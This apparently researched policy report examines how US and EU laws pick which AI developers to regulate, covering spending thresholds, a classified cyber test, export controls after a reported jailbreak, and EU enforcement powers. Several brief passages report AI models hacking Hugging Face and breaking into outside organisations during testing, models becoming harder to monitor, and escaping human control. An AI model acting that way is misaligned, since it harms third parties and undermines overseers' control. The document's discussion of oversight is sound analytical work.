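A bank near $10 billion in assets can slow its growth, or it can buy another bank and pass the threshold by a wide margin, so that the extra income covers the extra costs. The fee cap depends on assets at the end of the year, so a bank can also sell some in December. A developer would find it harder to avoid a 36-month spending test through timing, because a payment delayed by a month would still count a month later.

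Banks below a regulatory size threshold can still cause serious trouble. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for stricter rules to $250 billion in assets, while letting the Federal Reserve apply them to banks with at least $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. When it failed in March 2023, the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading.

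The comparison with banks also supports a spending test less than it first appears to, because a bank's assets earn it money, whereas research is an expense. Ball's own objection to compute thresholds therefore applies here too. If better methods halve the cost of research, a developer can do the same work and fall below the spending threshold. This matters more for efficient followers such as DeepSeek than for companies competing for the lead, which can spend the savings on more research.

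### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

As of early December 2026, no American law appears to use total research spending as a trigger for regulation. New York's original RAISE Act came closest, with a $100 million threshold for total compute cost, which the amendment removed.

The FRONTIER Act would be the first law to regulate AI developers by their research spending. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it grew out of a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which defined large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes co-sponsor Scott Franklin defending "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" as a way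 to spare smaller innovators.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which includes the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier, for developers above 10^26 operations | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents |
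| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess risk management continuously |

A Commerce Department official could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If dangerous models became much cheaper to develop, Congress would have to pass another law to bring more companies into the higher tiers.

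The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The summary names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws this clause targets. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

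## United States federal government: choosing models case by case

While Congress considers the FRONTIER Act, the executive branch has been deciding which models need government attention. In June 2026 it restricted models from two companies within two weeks, without publishing criteria for either decision. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system, meaning that developers need permission in practice though no statute requires it. One of the article's open questions is which models the system covers. The administration finished a written framework in August but has kept it secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials withheld the key documents even after reaching an agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for them.

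### A hacking test with a classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a "covered frontier model" by a single ability, skill at cyber operations. Training compute, cost, user numbers and the developer's size play no part. The order sets out four steps:

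1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides what level of ability makes a model "covered", after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that level.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together.

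The trigger therefore combines capability, an agency's judgement and the developer's consent. The wording leaves some doubt about who decides on an individual model, because it asks the NSA's director for a determination about the threshold, not individual models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Several summaries wrongly describe them as a period before public release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days.

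A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside this definition. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered models more broadly, as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. This broader description resembles the EU's standard. It isn't in the order, though the unpublished framework might contain something like it.

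The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the order invokes no statute that could support one. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied overseeing AI models at all, saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

### The letter of 12 June

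Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

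In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

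Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described it as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic thinks that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Fortune (2026) reported that officials rejected this argument and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. In a statement reproduced by IAPP, a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

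### Partial releases and approvals

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's reasons, which were that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases.

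OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day. It had shown officials what the models could do and, at their request, released them at first only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to RANE (2026), the company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" but considered it the best way to reach a wider release.

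The government lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He used the word "approve" even though the system has no licensing. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

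All of this happened before the order's framework existed. The agencies had until 1 August to write it, and no official has said that the NSA had set a threshold by June. The order therefore indicates what worried the government, but it can't otherwise explain why the government chose these models.

### The evidence behind each decision

| Date | Decision | Evidence made public | Who evaluated the model |
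|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None from the government; Anthropic described the reported bypass | Amazon researchers; the Commerce Department says it made its own assessment |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for approved organisations | A reference to "diversion risks", without test results | Commerce Department |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 goes only to selected partners | None | OpenAI previewed the models; no named government evaluator |
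| 30 June | Controls end | Anthropic's figures for a new safeguard | The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards |
| 8 July | GPT-5.6 cleared for broad release | None | No named government evaluator |

The best public account of how the government reached its decision on Anthropic comes from Jeffrey Kessler's answers to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

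Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own evaluators had a high opinion of safeguards that the department had judged inadequate. The two positions are compatible if CAISI reached its view after 12 June, or if officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model. Outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right without seeing CAISI's results.

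Anthropic reports that the new safeguard, a classifier that screens requests, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests. This suggests the department was judging the released product, including its safeguards, and not only what the underlying model could do. The European Commission ignores safeguards when it classifies a model, so the same improvement would not have moved Fable out of the EU's stricter tier.

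### Advantages of choosing case by case

The clearest advantage of choosing models case by case is speed. Officials sent the letter on the day of the calls, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The European Commission took ten months to designate ChatGPT after its reported user count passed the legal threshold. The American restriction also ended in less than three weeks, whereas changing a figure in a statute can require another law.

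An intelligence agency can also test models against weaknesses it could never describe in a public benchmark. Secrecy guards against leaked questions and deliberately low scores, and a developer can't escape the test by using less compute. If a company as small as Magic built a model with exceptional hacking skills for half a million dollars, every trigger based on compute, revenue or spending would miss it. The order's definition would cover the model, but the government would still have to learn that it existed.

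Some of these advantages don't require secret rules. The NSA could keep its test questions classified while publishing who decides, which kinds of ability count, how long a review lasts and how a developer can appeal. The EU publishes its criteria for designating models, and the Commission still judges each model individually.

### Rules that developers and the public cannot read

Developers can't easily evade a threshold that nobody can read, but they also struggle to comply with it. A developer can ask whether a model it is already building meets the threshold, but it can't work that out when planning a training run a year ahead. Early cooperation may not help either. Anthropic worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but still lost the model.

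The framework has done little to reduce the uncertainty. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and later sued. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Its index of the records lists a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). The index cites exemptions for classified material, information that other statutes keep secret, and privileged documents such as internal deliberations. The exemption for classified material could justify withholding a test score or a vulnerability, but it is hard to see why all seven pages would need it.

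Equal treatment is also difficult to check. If GPT-5.5 could do what the Amazon report showed Fable doing, the government restricted only one of two models with the same demonstrated ability. The administration says Fable's bypass exposed something worse. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found no clear reason why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were not concerned with only one company, though Anthropic had received an order backed by penalties rather than a request.

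Some critics suspect that the June controls were politically motivated. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, during a dispute over a military contract. Fortune reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, denied any connection and said the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly. The public record does not show that the letter was retaliation. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action may have been legitimate but warns that a president could give early access to one political party's committee and not the other's. The order has no rule against this, and a secret list of trusted partners would make it hard to detect.

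### Whether using a model is an export

Courts can review an agency's decision only if somebody has grounds to sue, and Executive Order 14409 creates no enforceable rights. The Commerce letter is easier to challenge because it rests on a statute and regulations. It used an "is-informed" notice, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Kessler testified that these notices, unlike licence applications, don't need other departments' approval.

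The main legal doubt is whether a company exports its model when a foreigner uses it over the internet. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, export rules cover the "release" of technology, but a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's parameters or code. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might use enough answers to distil the model. The essay argues that this reply is weak because, under the same rules, giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled person could reconstruct some of its source code.

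Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department's own opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as not subject to export controls. The regulation behind the letter also concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the restriction applied to every foreign national in the world. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have had little left to decide.

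Even a power that the government may not have can change how developers behave. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had concluded by 26 June that the voluntary programme was really a preapproval system. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

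### Writing a capability into a statute

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act takes almost the opposite approach to selection by officials, because the bill itself defines the systems it covers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of its listed "precursor" traits. Developers could read the definition in advance, and courts could apply it. But because the bill prohibits every system it covers, a badly drafted definition could do great harm.

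Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Whether banning a trait would do that depends on how much of the trait a model must show. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, but this is also a matter of degree. Developers already use models to write training code, generate training data and score other models' answers, so current models meet the definition if any such help counts. They probably don't if a model must design and train a better successor with no human involvement, but a regulator would struggle to prove when one did, since people choose the goals and supply the chips.

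A measurable version would need a task, a level of success and a limit on human help. For example, a law could cover any model that, given a fixed amount of compute and no human advice, can train a second model that beats a stated score. An evaluator could test for this, subject to the usual problems with capability tests. The drafters would have to defend their choice of score.

A trait such as escaping human control is also hard to define. The two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July already have it on a literal reading. A law meant to ban only models that people can't shut down would need to define that much more serious failure, preferably in a way that lets an evaluator test for it without causing it.

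### Would either approach have caught DeepSeek-V3?

Executive Order 14409 would probably not have covered DeepSeek-V3. The order followed concern about Anthropic's Mythos models, and no model completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack until 16 months after V3's release. V3 would have fallen far below a threshold set near that level of capability. The NSA could at least have run its classified tests on the published model.

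Covering V3 would have achieved little anyway. The order gives the government early access only if the developer invites it, and a Chinese company had no reason to invite the NSA. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on a published model can work only at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department might try to stop American cloud companies from offering V3 to foreigners, but people abroad would keep their copies.

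The bill's ban on superintelligence would not have covered V3 either, since V3 was nowhere near that level. A loose ban on self-improvement might have covered it, because DeepSeek used V3's own judgements of answers as feedback in the last stage of training, so the model literally helped to improve itself. But so many developers use similar methods that such a ban would have covered much of the industry, without singling out V3 for its unusual efficiency.

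Executive Order 13873, which concerns foreign adversaries' technology entering the United States, would have been a better tool for officials who wanted to restrict V3. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the order is a poor fit for Anthropic's models because it deals with imports. It fits a Chinese model better, but it would select V3 because of where DeepSeek is based, regardless of the model's capabilities.

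## Establishing the facts when developers do not disclose them

Nearly every regulatory trigger depends on facts that developers hold, such as training compute, research spending or user numbers. A regulator that can't obtain those facts has to rely on each developer to decide whether the law applies to it. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them on 24 August, when it sent formal information requests to providers of general-purpose models.

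### The first requests

According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

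Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions, but did not name them. The Commission left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that in October she named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

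The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern incidents from the summer, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the office judged insufficient. Uuk reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

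OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the answers in early December, and that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January.

No public account of these requests mentions a question about training compute or any other fact that determines a model's tier. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that the office expects providers to have checked the criteria for systemic risk themselves. So far, the office seems to have used its powers mainly on companies whose status nobody disputes.

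### Documents, model access and fines

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that the Act requires, plus any other information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and set a deadline.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The Commission can use this power if the documents were not enough to judge the provider's compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks from a model already in the stricter tier. If it finds a problem, Article 93 lets it ask the provider to fix the model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

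The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term used in the Digital Services Act. Under that act, a company can be fined for a false or misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer and can be fined if it doesn't, but it can challenge the decision in court.

The AI Act does not set out these two steps. Euractiv describes a similar sequence, in which an unanswered request leads to a second request and only then to a possible fine. But Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a refusal is punishable on its own. The Act's wording supports Stan, since Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. A company that does not reply will probably get a second request first, but one that gives a false figure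 may get no warning.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a small company could be fined well over 3% of its turnover.

The AI Office has few people to read the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 staff in the responsible unit in July. A New York Times article put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September (summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the AI Office as a whole was adding 38 people (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, McNeil, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose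 models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the unit stayed at 40 people and Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP came true, each person would supervise about four of them.

### Needing the facts to get the facts

To show that a model belongs in the stricter tier, a regulator may need facts that the developer has to disclose only if the model is in that tier.

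The EU has mostly avoided this by requiring basic documentation for every general-purpose model. Annex XI of the Act lists what the provider must record, including the number of parameters, training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use. The provider doesn't have to publish this documentation but must give it to the AI Office on request. The office can therefore ask for a model's compute without first showing that the model is above 10^25 FLOP.

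Open-source models present the same circular problem. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its parameters and architecture, doesn't have to prepare the Annex XI file or, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Both exemptions end if the model is in the stricter tier, so the office may have to prove that the model belongs there before the provider has to record its compute or appoint an EU representative to answer the office's letters.

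The exemption leaves a narrower gap than it might seem to, because a published architecture supplies one of the two numbers needed to estimate compute. The other is the number of training tokens. Open-source providers still have to publish a summary of their training data, but the Commission's template asks only for a broad size range, and the top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, that means:

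6 × (37 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or more

DeepSeek-V3 would need about 45 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and its developer would still tick the same size box in the public summary of training data. The AI Office would have to ask for the exact number of tokens. Euractiv reports that many developers have so far published only sketchy summaries or none.

Even a company without the open-source exemption might not yet have a complete file for a model released before August 2025. The deadline for those models is August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

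The hardest case for the office is a closed model that is below the compute threshold but unusually capable. On the Commission's reading, the provider of such a model has no duty to notify, so the office can't easily base a demand for test access on a suspected breach of that duty. The second ground in Article 92 applies only to models already in the tier. But an alert from the scientific panel lets the Commission use its powers to assess the matter the panel raised. The office could also pay for access and test the model like any other customer.

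The Act may not apply at all to a model that a company uses only internally. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so lawyers doubt that it covers the summer's hacking incidents. Stanciuc reports another view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission when a provider learns that a planned model will cross the threshold, because that duty can apply before training is finished.

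### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they publish about their main model and its use. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

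Part of the fall may have occurred because the researchers revised their questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The low scores for compute are still a problem for outsiders trying to apply a compute threshold. But the index measures what companies publish, so it doesn't show whether a low-scoring company has given the AI Office a complete file or whether a high-scoring company's published numbers are correct.

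### Estimating undisclosed compute

Epoch AI estimates training compute in three main ways.

The first method uses the model's active parameters and training tokens, and is the most accurate when the developer publishes both. Otherwise, an outsider can guess the model's size from its price and how fast it produces text, but a cheap, fast model might be small or just run on better hardware.

The second is the Commission's formula based on the number of chips, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. Executives sometimes mention the size of a cluster or the length of a training run, but they seldom say how much of the cluster the run used. Outsiders usually have to assume the share of peak speed.

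DeepSeek published enough to try both methods on V3. The first gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For the second, its 2.788 million chip hours at the H800's 16-bit speed and an assumed efficiency of 40% give:

(2.788 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The results agree closely, differing by about a fifth. But DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. An investigator who used the 8-bit speed and the 50% efficiency from the Commission's example would get 9.9 × 10^24, three times the first estimate and just below the EU's threshold. Both calculations use the same chip hours, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed speed and efficiency.

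The third method estimates compute from benchmark results. Epoch AI finds how scores rise with compute among models whose compute is known, then uses that relationship to estimate another model's compute from its score. This assumes that the developer was about as efficient as its rivals. For a model like Magic's, the estimate could be fifty times too high. Distillation and reasoning training cause the same kind of error.

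Estimating compute from benchmark scores is therefore of little use for finding efficient models. The scores already show that a model is strong, and the compute figure derived from them is probably too high. The Commission could instead use the scores directly as evidence for designation.

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each estimate. The table shows how high the central estimate must be for the whole error range to lie above a legal threshold.

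| Label | Intended accuracy | Estimate needed to clear 10^25 | Estimate needed to clear 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 30 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 |

By comparison, the Commission wants providers' own estimates to be accurate to within 30%. An outside estimate can settle a model's status only if the model is far from the threshold.

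### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 10^25 line

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 without publishing its parameter count, training tokens or compute. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay the following January that the model had cost "a few $10M's to train". Dividing that cost by the hourly rental price of an H100 and multiplying by the number of operations an H100 performs in an hour gives a range for the training compute.

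| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Price per chip hour | $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Chip hours | 6.7 million | 15 million | 33 million |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Training compute | 7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |

The middle estimate is twice the EU's threshold, but the range extends below it. The whole range is below the American threshold of 10^26, so on these assumptions the model would not count as a frontier model in California or New York.

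The true uncertainty is wider than the table shows because Amodei didn't say which chips Anthropic used or whether the cost included failed runs and later training stages. But the low case combines three unfavourable guesses, so the model was probably above 10^25. That likelihood would be a good reason for the AI Office to ask Anthropic for the number, which Anthropic could provide from its own records in an afternoon.

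### Records and witnesses outside the model

Investigators can also use evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's own published figures.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Does it exist before release? | Strength in a legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's records | How many chips a customer rented, and when | Yes | Strong on chip hours, if something links them to the model |
| Electricity use | The most computing a site could have done | Yes | Weak alone |
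| Audited accounts | Total revenue and spending | Seldom, for the year that matters | Strong on totals, weak on a single training run |
| Whistleblowers | Internal figures, or a training run the company hid | Yes | Strong with documents, weaker from memory |
| Outside evaluators | What the model can do under stated conditions | Only with early access | Strong if another team can repeat the test |

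Cloud records come closest to proving training compute, because the cloud company has its own reasons to measure use correctly. They don't show whether the customer used the hours to train one large model or many small ones. The Commission also can't simply demand them from the cloud company, since Article 91 requests go to the provider of the model under investigation. It would have to ask the provider for its invoices or persuade the cloud company to cooperate. Developers that own their chips have no rental records.

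Electricity is easier to observe. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centres from permits and satellite pictures, which show the cooling equipment. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip hours at 40% efficiency, so:

70 million × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 98 million kilowatt-hours

If training a model takes about 98 gigawatt-hours of electricity, a 100-megawatt data centre would use that much in 41 days. This calculation can show that a company had the means to train the model, but not that it did, because answering customers' questions uses the same chips and electricity. It is more useful for ruling models out, since a developer whose only site could draw 5 megawatts would need more than two years of continuous running.

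Financial filings give reliable totals, but a company reports its spending on computing for all its models together, and the filings arrive months after the money is spent. They are good evidence of whether a developer has met a revenue or research-spending trigger, but for a compute threshold they can do little more than make the developer's account more or less believable.

An employee may know exactly how many tokens a model was trained on. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower tool, a complaint tool, and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the Act since August 2026. But many of the relevant employees work in the United States or China, where an EU authority can do little for someone who loses their job for reporting.

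California's SB 53 gives special protections only to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. This may leave out an engineer who knows only that a training run passed 10^26 operations, though that engineer could still rely on the state's general law protecting employees who report illegal conduct. In either case, a tip is most useful for telling the regulator which document to request, because a log file is harder to dispute in court than a former employee's memory.

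Outside evaluators provide the best evidence of capability, but developers usually decide which evaluators get access and when. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Days later, Amodei committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, which would make access less dependent on developers' changing decisions.

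Evaluators' numbers also depend on choices that can look purely technical. When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena considers this defensible. It errs towards overstating what the model can do, which suits a trigger based on capability. But if another company counted refusals as failures, a regulator could not directly compare the two companies' published scores. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a standard list of such choices, so that every provider has to explain its decision on each one.

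### Who has to prove what

In the EU, the burden of proof depends on how a model enters the stricter tier. If the Commission thinks a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP but the provider hasn't notified it, the Commission has to establish that the model is above the threshold. Once it does, the provider has to rebut the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. If the Commission wants to designate a model below the threshold, the burden stays with the Commission.

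The Act doesn't say that the Commission may assume the worst when a provider withholds its compute figure. The Zalando judgment under the Digital Services Act suggests that the EU's courts might allow something similar when a company can't supply a better figure. A court might be less willing to accept this for training compute, where a wrong assumption could be off by a factor of thirty. Fining the provider for refusing to answer is safer for the Commission.

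The two American states leave more to the developer.

| | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main enforcer | The Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, and the new office for disclosure statements |
| Must a covered developer report its compute without being asked? | When it notifies a model above the threshold | No | No |
| Power to demand documents | In the AI Act itself | Mainly the attorney general's general powers | The same, plus what the new office asks for in its forms |
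| Power to test a model | Yes | None in the act | None in the act |
| Who must prove that a developer is covered? | The Commission, with the help of a presumption | The state | The state |

In a civil lawsuit in either state, the attorney general would normally have to show that the developer more likely than not passed 10^26 operations and, for the full duties, $500 million in revenue. An outside estimate of 2 × 10^26 operations might justify opening an investigation or filing the case. The state could then use the court process to demand the developer's training logs, which would replace the estimate. Getting that far is difficult because neither state routinely collects the number that would show a developer had failed to comply.

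The EU has stronger formal powers, but they come with procedural limits. Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) reproduces the rule that gives the Commission sole power to enforce this part of the Act, subject to the procedural guarantees in Article 94. These include hearing a provider's side before making a decision and giving reasons for it. The provider can then go to the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine. Those courts usually give the Commission some discretion on complex technical judgements but check whether its facts are accurate and complete. A provider would therefore find it much harder to challenge a compute figure from its own file than one estimated from a newspaper report about a data centre.

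### Trade secrets

Trade secrecy rarely prevents a regulator from obtaining information, but the regulator often can't disclose what it learns. The AI Act requires officials to keep any business secrets and source code they obtain confidential. The Commission's list of models in the stricter tier must also respect trade secrets. The names of released models are hardly secret, so the Commission should still be able to publish the list, but it may well have to leave out compute figures.

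SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, along with details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders can therefore see that something is missing, and the attorney general can later find out what it was. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law.

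Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping some of this information secret. Competitors who knew how many parameters and tokens went into a successful model could use those figures to decide how to spend their own money. Total compute reveals less, because many combinations of model size and data produce the same total. A regulator could publish only whether a model is above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Researchers could then check the list against their own estimates, and the model's design would stay secret.

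Confidentiality causes another problem when the Commission designates a model by comparing it with the most advanced ones. If the comparison relies on confidential test results from OpenAI or Google, a company such as DeepSeek could fairly ask to see the evidence against it. In competition cases, the Commission handles this by providing summaries that leave out the secrets or by showing the full documents only to the company's outside lawyers and experts. With AI models, the Commission could avoid most of the dispute by testing the publicly available versions of all the models itself and giving DeepSeek the complete results.
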